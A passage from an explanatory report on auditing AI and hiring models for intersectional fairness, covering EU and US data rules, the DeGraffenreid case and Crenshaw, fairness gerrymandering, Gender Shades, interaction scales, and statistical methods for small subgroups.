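The result therefore depends on the chosen ranges, and a firm that wants a reassuring answer could pick narrow ones. A better test would be to ask a random sample of applicants for their race and compare their answers with the inferred labels. A few hundred replies would give a rough idea of the errors among selected and rejected applicants, although people who refuse to answer may differ from those who reply. BISG also estimates how people identify themselves, so it is less suited to studying how recruiters see them.

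### Letting software search for badly served groups

An evaluator can use software to search for people the model serves badly, instead of testing groups someone has chosen. The software might try every combination of a few attributes, or learn to predict where the model makes mistakes.

*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) divides 3,550 people into two equal groups, one on which a classifier performs well and one on which it performs poorly. Black people made up 27.2 per cent of the poorly served group and 13.5 per cent of the other. College graduates made up 12.1 per cent of the poorly served group and 32.1 per cent of the other. The poorly served group also had lower incomes and higher blood pressure, but the ratio of men to women was about the same in both.

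A result like this suggests where to look next, but it doesn't show that the classifier works badly for Black people as a group. White people were still the largest racial group among the poorly served, at 41.5 per cent. Race, education, income and blood pressure are also related to one another, so an apparent link between one of them and poor performance could be due to another.

Searches produce false alarms because they make many comparisons. Ten yes-or-no attributes, taken one, two or three at a time, define 1,160 groups. Even if the model were equally accurate for all of them, testing each group at the 5 per cent level would flag 58 on average. The evaluator could require much stronger evidence for each group, for example by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 1,160, but would then miss many real problems.

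A holdout sample deals with this more efficiently. The evaluator sets aside a random half of the applicants, searches the other half for the few worst groups, and writes down exact definitions of those groups before testing them on the half set aside.

Suppose the model is 80 per cent accurate overall and the search finds five groups with accuracies near 66 per cent. In the holdout sample, four of them score between 78 and 82 per cent, which suggests that their poor results were mostly luck. The fifth contains 200 people and scores 71 per cent, more than three standard errors below the overall figure. That is strong evidence of a real difference, even after allowing for five tests. The evaluator should report 71 per cent rather than 66, because the search tended to select groups that happened to do unusually badly.

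The holdout sample is a fair test only once, because the false alarms return if the evaluator adjusts a group's definition after seeing the result and tests again on the same sample. Splitting the data also makes small groups harder to detect. If recruiters undervalued some applicants in the original records, both halves contain the same bias, so the holdout can't reveal it.

### Europe's rule on sensitive data

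Most of these checks require data on who belongs to which group, and the law may restrict collecting it. European data protection law gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not age or sex. The AI Act allows specially protected data to be used to detect and correct bias, but this exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems.

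The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. The reason given in the regulation is that bias can arise in these cases too, for example when a public body uses a risk score to decide who gets a permit.

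Organisations have to meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- nobody outside the organisation receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first;
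- its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

Calculating how far mislabelling people's groups can distort a gap could help a firm meet the first and last conditions. The ban on outside access is more awkward because, read strictly, it would prevent an independent auditor from receiving the data, and the firm would have to run the auditor's tests itself. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat an audit later.

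Privacy is the main argument for such tight limits, because a list of people's religions or illnesses can do great harm if it leaks. The National Law Review reports that when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the exception to stay strictly necessary, clearly limited and well protected. The final text largely follows that advice. The broader permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, but the duties on providers of high-risk systems do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many of those duties, including the ones for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

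### America's plan to end workforce reports

The United States may soon collect less demographic data. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to send the EEOC an annual count of their staff by sex, race and type of job, on form EEO-1. For federal contractors, the threshold has been 50 workers. According to ABC News, the reports usually cover more than 50 million employees. In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose abolishing the reports, along with similar ones from unions, schools and local governments.

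The EEOC's main argument is constitutional. American courts allow the government to classify people by race only for a compelling reason and in a narrowly tailored way. The agency thinks that collecting data from every large employer, without any complaint against them, probably fails this test. It would instead request records when it investigates a particular charge. It also repeats the Office of Legal Counsel's warning about employers who discriminate to close a gap. It fears that employers who see no gap may wrongly assume they have obeyed the law. It adds that the reports are costly for employers and for the agency itself, which has a small budget.

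The agency also objects that the form counts both Koreans and Indians as Asian, so it can't show whether an employer favours one over the other. This is a good criticism, but it is at least as strong a reason to use finer categories as to have none.

Opponents of ending the data collection argue that the reports reveal patterns that individual complaints miss. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights: "If you cannot measure problems, you cannot address them." The EEOC has used the data to set its priorities and inform some investigations. The reports also show why the choice of group matters. Women held 34.5 per cent of senior posts in 2023, up from 29.2 per cent a decade earlier. By then, White and Asian women's share of these posts had reached their share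 of the overall workforce, but Black and Hispanic women's share was still far below theirs.

The opponents seem right about complaints, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer treated anyone else. But the EEO-1 counts the people a company employs, not those who applied, so it can't be used to calculate selection rates or show whether a hiring model is fair. Whether employers keep applicant records matters more to auditors of such models, and the EEOC's separate plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines could affect that.

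The public sent nearly 3,000 comments on the proposal before the August deadline, and Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments* describes sharp disagreement over whether the data are useful or constitutional. Employers must file until a final rule takes effect. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60 year old workforce demographic reporting requirements* points out that some would still have to report to their states after that. California, for instance, requires annual pay data from private employers with at least 100 workers, at least one of them in the state.

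## What a disparity at the intersection of groups means

The EEOC's workforce reports showed that women's share of senior posts can rise while Black and Hispanic women stay far behind. People who share two or more attributes, such as Black women, form an intersectional group. A low figure for Black women could reflect the combined disadvantages that women and Black people each face, or a disadvantage that only Black women face. An American court faced this problem in 1976.

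### Five workers against General Motors

Until May 1970, General Motors (GM) kept women off the assembly line at its St Louis plant, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. Some women made seats and upholstery there, but none of them was Black. The Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), records that the plant employed one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. When a recession came, GM laid off the most recently hired workers first, under its agreement with the union. In January 1974 it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off about a quarter of all workers, including every Black woman in production.

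In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), five Black women argued that GM's seniority rule continued the effects of the company's earlier discrimination. The federal district court for eastern Missouri refused to treat Black women as a separate group. The plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two, because the judge thought combining them would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended.

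The court decided the sex claim partly by asking whether GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not by comparing layoff rates. GM had, so the court concluded that the seniority rule had no earlier sex discrimination to perpetuate. But those women were white. The court thought the race claim was viable, but wanted the plaintiffs to pursue it through another lawsuit about race discrimination by GM. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim.

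The case became famous through *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), which made "intersectionality" a standard term. Crenshaw argues that the court defined sex discrimination by white women's experience, and that the law tends to define race discrimination by Black men's. Black women are then protected only where their experience matches that of one of these groups. An employer that hires white women and Black men but no Black women can answer a sex discrimination claim by pointing to the white women, and a race discrimination claim by pointing to the Black men.

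After two new Supreme Court decisions, the appeals court upheld part of the result on other grounds, but it did not fully accept the district court's reasoning. Other courts soon ruled that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group.

### A claim about institutions

Crenshaw's criticism is broader than a demand for statistics on Black women. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), a Black woman had figures showing that women held between 2 and 7 per cent of the company's supervisory posts. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, which left her with figures on Black women alone. The court noted that promoting just two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, and found that she had not made a prima facie case. In another case, two Black women proved race discrimination at a pharmaceutical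 plant, but the court refused to extend the remedy to Black men.

In one case a court grouped Black women with white women, and in the others courts separated Black women from people who shared their complaint. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several at once, can cause an accident. Black women may face discrimination much like that faced by white women, much like that faced by Black men, both kinds together, or a kind that only Black women face. A plaintiff might therefore need figures on all women in one case and on Black women alone in another.

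Crenshaw's central claim is that institutions treat people with a single disadvantage as the standard case. Part of her evidence is how courts treated white men who complained of reverse discrimination. These men's claims usually combine race and sex too, since they don't allege that the employer disfavoured white women or Black men. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining the two.

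A subgroup gap describes only results, not the rules that produced them. GM hired 137 Black women in 1973, so an audit of that year's hiring might have looked reassuring. But it would not have shown that the seniority rule made those jobs the first to be cut in the next layoffs.

### Equal by sex and equal by race

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how separate tests for race and gender can fail. Suppose applicants are divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model selects all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else. Each test would find equal selection rates of 50%, even though the model rejects every Black woman and every white man.

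| Share selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can select half of the men and half of the women, and half of the Black and half of the white applicants, yet never select a Black woman or a white man. Separate audits of sex and race would find no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It needn't be deliberate, and they found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

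Separate tests for sex and race can also find a gap and point to the wrong remedy. Suppose an employer selects no Black women and half of the applicants in every other group. If one in twenty of the women is Black, the selection rate for women is 47.5 per cent, against 50 for men, which looks harmless. If Black applicants are evenly divided between the sexes, their rate is 25 per cent, against 50 for white applicants, so the test for race shows a large gap. But the employer could close most of that gap by hiring more Black men, while still hiring no Black women.

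Checking every pair of attributes doesn't rule out gerrymandering either. Suppose disability is added as a third attribute, all eight combined groups are equal in size, and the model selects exactly those people who fit an odd number of the descriptions "woman", "Black" and "disabled". Every group defined by one or two attributes then has a selection rate of 50 per cent, but four of the eight groups defined by all three have a rate of zero.

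### Gender Shades

The best-known measurement of an intersectional gap is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Because existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of white people and men, they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each one by sex and by lighter or darker skin.

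The table shows the range of error rates across the three programs. The figures come from *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022), which refers to Black and white people, although the original study compared skin tones.

| Group | Error rates |
|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | below 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7–7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7–12.0% |
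| Darker-skinned women | 20.8–34.7% |

Separate comparisons by gender and by skin color also showed that the programs did worse on women and on people with darker skin, but on their own they would not have shown how heavily the errors fell on darker-skinned women.

These results are out of date. In a follow-up published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 per cent for Microsoft, 4 per cent for Face++ and 17 per cent for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of about 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. This suggests that publicity from the first study helped, although the companies may have had other reasons to improve their software. NIST's more recent tables cover a different task, telling individuals apart.

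### Worse than which sum?

Crenshaw describes the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An evaluator looking for such an effect in error rates has to decide how to combine the separate effects of race and sex. Suppose a model's error rate is 2 per cent for white men, 4 per cent for white women, 5 per cent for Black men and 10 per cent for Black women.

On the additive scale, being a woman adds 2 points to the white male rate of 2 per cent, and being Black adds 3. This predicts a rate of 7 per cent for Black women, 3 points below their actual rate of 10 per cent. On the multiplicative scale, being a woman doubles the rate and being Black multiplies it by 2.5. This predicts 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10 per cent, which matches the actual rate.

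The disagreement is not a quirk of these numbers. Let $p$ be the rate for white men, and let $a$ and $b$ be the points added by being a woman and by being Black. The multiplicative prediction is

$$p \times \frac{p+a}{p} \times \frac{p+b}{p} = p + a + b + \frac{ab}{p},$$

which differs from the additive prediction by $ab/p$, here 2 × 3 / 2 = 3 points. Whenever both attributes matter, the two scales give different predictions, so at least one of them will show an interaction, a joint effect that the separate effects don't predict.

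The result on the multiplicative scale also depends on whether one uses error rates or success rates. The model's success rates for the four groups are 98, 96, 95 and 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives an expected rate of 96 × 95 / 98 = 93 per cent for Black women, 3 points above their actual rate, whereas the same calculation with error rates showed no gap. On the additive scale, the gap is 3 points with either measure.

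*Gender Shades* reports that IBM's program misclassified 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men, 7.1 per cent of lighter-skinned women, 12.0 per cent of darker-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The additive prediction for the last group is 18.8 per cent, nearly 16 points below the actual rate. The multiplicative prediction is an impossible 284 per cent, because it multiplies two ratios that are very large when the baseline rate is only 0.3 per cent.

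### Which scale suits which question

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often study people exposed to two hazards. In a 1979 study of American insulation workers, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared deaths from lung cancer.

| Deaths per 100,000 person-years | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 58 |
| Smokers | 123 | 602 |

Asbestos multiplied the death rate by about five in both rows, so there was almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But it was associated with 47 extra deaths among non-smokers and 479 among smokers. A health department that could protect only some workers from asbestos would save far more lives by starting with the smokers. The additive scale suits questions about where an intervention would prevent the most harm. The multiplicative scale is more useful for predicting the effect of asbestos in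 a population with a different underlying rate of lung cancer, if the ratio is likely to stay the same. Epidemiologists often advise reporting both scales, along with the rates themselves.

The same reasoning applies to the model with error rates of 2, 4, 5 and 10 per cent. Closing the racial gap would prevent 3 errors per hundred Black men and 6 per hundred Black women. That is a good reason to look at Black women first, even though there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

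The additive scale can mislead someone looking for causes. Suppose applicants must pass a test and then an interview. The test is biased only by sex, with 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women passing. The interview is biased only by race, with 50 per cent of white candidates and 30 per cent of Black candidates passing.

| Share hired | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 30% |
| Black | 24% | 18% |

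Adding the separate effects predicts that 14 per cent of Black women will get the job (40 − 10 − 16), but 18 per cent do. Black women face both biases in full and have the lowest rate of any group. Their rate is still higher than predicted because an applicant who has already failed the test can't also fail the interview. When separate stages each remove a share of the applicants, the multiplicative scale is the natural one, and it correctly shows no interaction here.

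An interaction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious wrong. Black women in this example have a strong complaint without one.

### Do fairness metrics detect interactions?

Most summary statistics for intersectional groups aren't designed to separate an interaction from the effects of each attribute. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions with several kinds of bias. The metrics they tested, such as one based on the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest, were higher when sex and race each had a separate effect than when only the combination mattered. That ranking partly reflects how strong they made each bias. More generally, the metrics rose with both kinds of bias, so the same score could come from either.

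An evaluator who wants to know about the interaction can calculate it directly. On the additive scale, which Kanubala and Valera use, it is

$$p_{\text{Black women}} - p_{\text{white women}} - p_{\text{Black men}} + p_{\text{white men}}.$$

They reserve the term "intersectional discrimination" for cases where this is not zero but sex and race have no average effect of their own. When the four groups are equal in size, the averages can balance across both sex and race only if white men do exactly as badly as Black women, as in the gerrymandering table. An employer that rejects only Black women would not meet this definition, because rejecting them also lowers the averages for women and for Black people. Kanubala and Valera's scheme would class this as "compounded" discrimination, though it closely resembles the situation that Crenshaw's article made famous.

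### The case against subgroup parity

Computer scientists usually call a model intersectionally fair if some statistic is roughly equal across all combinations of the chosen attributes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed an influential version, which extends the idea behind the four-fifths rule to every combination. Kong, a philosopher, thinks this approach misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness.

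Kong's first objection to splitting test results into finer groups is that it considers race and sex instead of racism and sexism. Face analysis programs may have failed on Black women because the training photographs included too few of them, but Kong asks why there were so few. Poorly paid online workers often collect the images, and they may think of white men as typical humans without realizing it. The engineers who use the images are mostly white men and may not notice the bias either. Splitting the results into finer groups doesn't change how the images are collected or who works with them.

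The second complaint is that nobody can say where to stop splitting groups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups, many of them empty. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit their method to groups with a simple definition and enough data. Kong replies that some groups are rare in the data because of the oppression they face, so leaving them out is another kind of gerrymandering. The weighting used by Kearns and colleagues adds to this worry because it allows larger gaps for smaller groups, as Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*.

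Some groups are missing from a system's categories. Kong quotes Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person, on airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for "male" or "female", and the scanner then flags any part of the body that doesn't fit the chosen type. An auditor can't compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travellers if the system has no category for them.

Kong argues that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a subject in which Black people earned only 1.1 per cent of American doctorates in a 2018 survey. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and the make-up of the subject changes little. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two or even all three of the women.

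The last argument is about how to share out scarce places. It is a much weaker objection to comparing error rates, because making a face analysis program worse for white men would do nothing to repair past injustice. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions would also be an obstacle to Kong's remedy. The problem of where to stop dividing groups is real, but it is most serious for an evaluator who chooses groups by statistics alone. One who chooses them for other reasons, such as disadvantage, can defend the choice to people who disagree.

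Kong's point about causes is the strongest, and a review of 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality gives it some support. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) found that nearly all the papers dealt in some way with the complexity of people's identities, usually by combining attributes, but only 57 per cent dealt with social context and 53 per cent with power. These counts are generous, since a paper had to address only one of the reviewers' questions on a theme to qualify, and rough, since 19 of the papers had as few as one rater. Ovalle and colleagues object to treating subgroup comparisons as the whole of intersectionality, not to the comparisons themselves.

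### The case for measuring anyway

On appeal, the plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* argued that they should be able to make a prima facie case with a subgroup statistic showing how few Black women GM employed. A court that refuses to look at such a figure worsens the problem Crenshaw describes. Kong also relies on the error rates from *Gender Shades* to show that the programs failed Black women.

Some people who measure these gaps also consider their social meaning. Foulds and colleagues write that fairness has social, political, philosophical and legal sides as well as a technical one. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, concede that statistics ignore differences within each group, but still recommend evaluating a model on as many known groups as possible.

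A statistic can also take account of existing inequality. Using census data from California, researchers ranked groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the data, such as a high income, and then by the model's true positive rate. The two rankings were very similar, even after the researchers applied the usual methods for reducing gaps. The max-min difference can't show this pattern, because it can shrink while the same groups stay at the bottom.

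### Evidence to set beside the gap

Kong describes a hypothetical company that trains a hiring model on 25 years of applications to predict who will succeed there. The company defines success as staying for at least four years and earning at least one promotion. It hardly ever promoted its Asian women employees, and many of them left, so the model learns to prefer white men to Asian women.

Someone who favours measurement would want the selection rates for Asian women, Asian men, white women and white men, with the number of applicants in each group and the uncertainty around each rate. Following Wang and colleagues, they would also compare these rates with the company's past promotion rates, to check whether the model had reproduced the old ranking of the groups. The four selection rates would show whether Asian women did worse than expected from the separate gaps for sex and race, on whichever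 scale suited the question.

A critic such as Kong would ask why the company had promoted so few Asian women and who had decided that promotion was the test of success. The answers, which could come from personnel files and interviews with women who left, would change what the company ought to do. If managers had passed over good employees, adjusting the model to select every group at the same rate would bring more Asian women into a company that still didn't promote them, and many might leave within four years.

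## Measuring intersectional groups that contain few people

An auditor of Kong's hypothetical company would want to know the selection rate for Asian women. If only a dozen had applied, changing one decision would move that rate by about eight percentage points. Intersectional groups shrink quickly as an evaluator adds attributes. Combining two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups, three religious categories and a yes-or-no record of disability produces 360 groups.

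### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a model is right for 80 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another. An auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing the gap. By the formula in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, with a two-sided test and no tolerance, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

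Auditing 360 groups requires about 390,000 people whose correct outcomes have been verified. If the auditor also divides the 5 per cent significance level by 360 to limit false alarms, each group needs about 3,000 people.

A simple random sample would need to include more than a million applicants to supply 1,090 people from a group that makes up one in a thousand. The tutorial therefore recommends sampling each group separately, in proportion to how much the metric varies within it rather than to its share of the population. Some metrics also need more data than others. In the tutorial's example of a model that predicts income, checking true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as checking selection rates.

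Few real datasets come close to these numbers. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than ten people.

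### A minimum for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the usual fairness measures become meaningless for groups this small. A model's accuracy for a group of one person is either 0 or 100 per cent, so a max-min difference that includes such groups will almost certainly be large. The researchers set three conditions for a better measure.

*Minimal justice* forbids a lower standard for some groups than for others. Kearns and colleagues' method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population and still pass.

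*Consistent conceptualization* requires a measure to apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. A definition by Molina and Loiseau fails this requirement, in their view, because it demands equality but allows a few people to face severe discrimination.

*Incentive compatibility* means that a measure shouldn't reward developers for ignorance or for deliberate errors. Suppose a model is 85 per cent accurate overall but 15 per cent accurate for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.007. If the developers collect more data and the group's share rises to 2 per cent, the weighted gap doubles to 0.014. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes before they collect the data and fails afterwards, though it treats nobody worse.

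Himmelreich and colleagues would set a minimum level of performance for every group, as in the cancer screening example. If $m$ is the measured accuracy for a group of $n$ people, they calculate the interval

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

and compare it with the minimum. The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair, and fails it only if some group's whole interval lies below the minimum. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair, and passes it only if every group's whole interval lies above. The next table applies both tests to three invented groups, with a minimum of 75 per cent.

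| People in group | Measured accuracy | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 78–82% | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 80% | 65–95% | Pass | Fail |
| 20 | 60% | 42–78% | Pass | Fail |

Both tests meet the first two conditions, because they hold every group to the same minimum. But the optimistic test passes the last group even though the model was wrong about eight of 20 people. Himmelreich and colleagues concede that this test may encourage a developer not to look for more data. To see whether it does, they trained models on growing shares of the lowest-scoring groups in 18 public datasets, and scores on both tests tended to rise. This is only weak reassurance, because they measured accuracy partly on the same people the models had trained on.

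The pessimist's test is safer for small groups, but it is very hard to pass. If a good model had an 80 per cent chance of passing for each of 360 groups, it would almost never pass for all of them. The formula also fails for perfect scores. If a model is right about all three members of a group, the interval has zero width, so the test counts the model as 100 per cent accurate for that group. An exact calculation supports only the claim that the true accuracy is above 37 per cent. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups, uses a different kind of interval for one of its metrics when a group has 50 people or fewer, because the standard kind is unreliable for groups that small.

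### Showing that a gap is small

With little data, an ordinary significance test will usually find no gap, even if there is a serious one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, as the FDA's draft limits for oximeters do. It supposes that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance $\delta$, and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions:

$$\frac{\hat{\Delta} + \delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\delta - \hat{\Delta}}{SE} > 1.645,$$

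where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured gap and $SE$ its standard error. This amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The table shows how the two kinds of test would treat three invented results, for a model that is about 80 per cent accurate and a tolerance of five points.

| People per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
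|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | −1 to 17 | No gap detected | Could exceed 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | −2 to 4 | No gap detected | Within 5 points |
| 50,000 | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 | Gap detected | Within 5 points |

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulatory audits because they require the firm to prove that it complies, so the firm benefits from collecting more data.

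Equivalence tests don't make small groups easier to measure. Showing that a gap is within five points takes about 1,100 people per group, even if the true gap is zero. For a group of 20 compared with everyone else, the interval extends about 15 points either way, so even a measured gap of zero would fail the test. The auditor could then report only that the result is inconclusive. *KAISEN* adds information by reporting the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect, which would be more than 25 points for a group of 20.

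Other methods help an auditor handle many groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate limits on the gaps for a collection of groups together, or flag the groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance such as five points. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use separate procedures for certifying that a model has exceeded a tolerance, where the main worry is a false accusation, and for screening, where it is missing a group. Screening seems the better aim for tiny groups, provided that someone follows up the results.

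### Borrowing from other groups

The double-corrected estimator removes noise from a summary of all the groups, but it doesn't improve the figure for any one of them. To improve a single group's figure, statisticians use information from outside that group.

The simplest method adds imaginary people. Foulds and colleagues measure unfairness by $\epsilon$, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' chances of the same outcome. Equality gives 0, and an impact ratio of 0.8 gives 0.22. If a model selects nobody from a group of five, the ratio is infinite. Their smoothed version therefore estimates each selection rate as

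$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number selected} + \alpha}{\text{number in group} + 2\alpha},$$

as if $\alpha$ more people had been selected and $\alpha$ more rejected. The method assumes that every group starts from an even split between selection and rejection, and the choice of $\alpha$ can decide the answer. Suppose the model also selects 300 people from a group of 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for the group of five is 2 per cent and $\epsilon$ is 2.7. With $\alpha = 1$, they are 14 per cent and 0.74. With $\alpha = 10$, the group from which the model selected nobody has an estimated rate of 40 per cent, so it appears to be favoured.

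Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, proposed a method that does learn from other groups. It predicts each group's rate from its members' separate attributes, and lets the estimate move away from this prediction if the group's own data justify it:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\beta \cdot s_j + c,\ \sigma^2),$$

where $s_j$ lists the attributes of group $j$. To test it, they estimated $\epsilon$ from 1 per cent of two datasets and compared the results with a consensus estimate from all the data. The table gives the average error.

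| Method | Adult census data | COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Separate attributes only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Separate attributes, with room for deviation | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Modelling the attributes helped a great deal, though no method was best on both datasets. Even the smallest errors were about 0.22, the distance between equality and the four-fifths threshold, so one could not tell from such a small sample which side of the threshold a model was on.

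Health researchers use a similar approach called MAIHDA, a multilevel model in which people belong to intersectional groups. In its simplest form, described by Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own result $\bar{y}_j$ and the overall mean $\hat{\beta}_0$:

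$$\tilde{y}_j = R_j\,\bar{y}_j + (1-R_j)\,\hat{\beta}_0, \qquad R_j = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between groups, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between people in the same group, and $n_j$ is the size of group $j$. A fuller version replaces the overall mean with a prediction that adds up the separate effects of sex, race and so on. The method assumes that groups' deviations from this prediction follow a normal distribution, under which extreme deviations are very rare.

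Evans and colleagues demonstrate the simple version on 33,000 simulated people in 384 groups. The groups' raw average scores on a blood sugar test ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, and the pooled estimates from 34.2 to 48.1. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on 192 simulated groups. In small samples, calculating each group's rate separately worked badly, and adding up the separate effects beat most methods except MAIHDA. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports some evidence from pairs of identical real drug trials that pooled estimates for subgroups can predict results better than standard ones.

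Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression chooses how much to pool by minimising

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lvert\theta_k\rvert.$$

$Z_a$ is the raw result for group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is its sampling variance, and $\phi^a$ describes the group by its race, age, sex and other features, such as earlier hospital visits, and includes a marker unique to that group. The second term penalizes every feature the model uses. At $\lambda = 0$ the method returns the raw results, and at a very high $\lambda$ it gives every group the same estimate. The underlying assumption is that a few features explain most of the differences between groups, so most groups don't need their own marker.

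To check the estimates, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Their method was much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer, but two simpler pooling methods did nearly as well. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower than standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20 per cent reduction is roughly equivalent to having 56 per cent more people, so the six Hispanic women over 80 would count as about nine.

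They also analysed transcripts from five companies' speech recognition programs. When they treated 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers as independent, race and sex seemed to interact. But after they averaged each speaker's clips, the separate effects of race and sex were enough to explain the error rates. An auditor who counts recordings instead of people can easily overestimate how much evidence there is.

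### What pooling can hide

Pooled estimates are better on average because they pull in extreme results, most of which are luck. That is little comfort to a small group whose extreme result is real. Suppose a model is 50 per cent accurate on a test of Black women, and the separate effects of race and sex predict 82 per cent. Groups typically deviate from such predictions by three points. The fuller version of MAIHDA would give these estimates:

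| Black women tested | Weight on their own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 80% |
| 100 | 38% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 55% |

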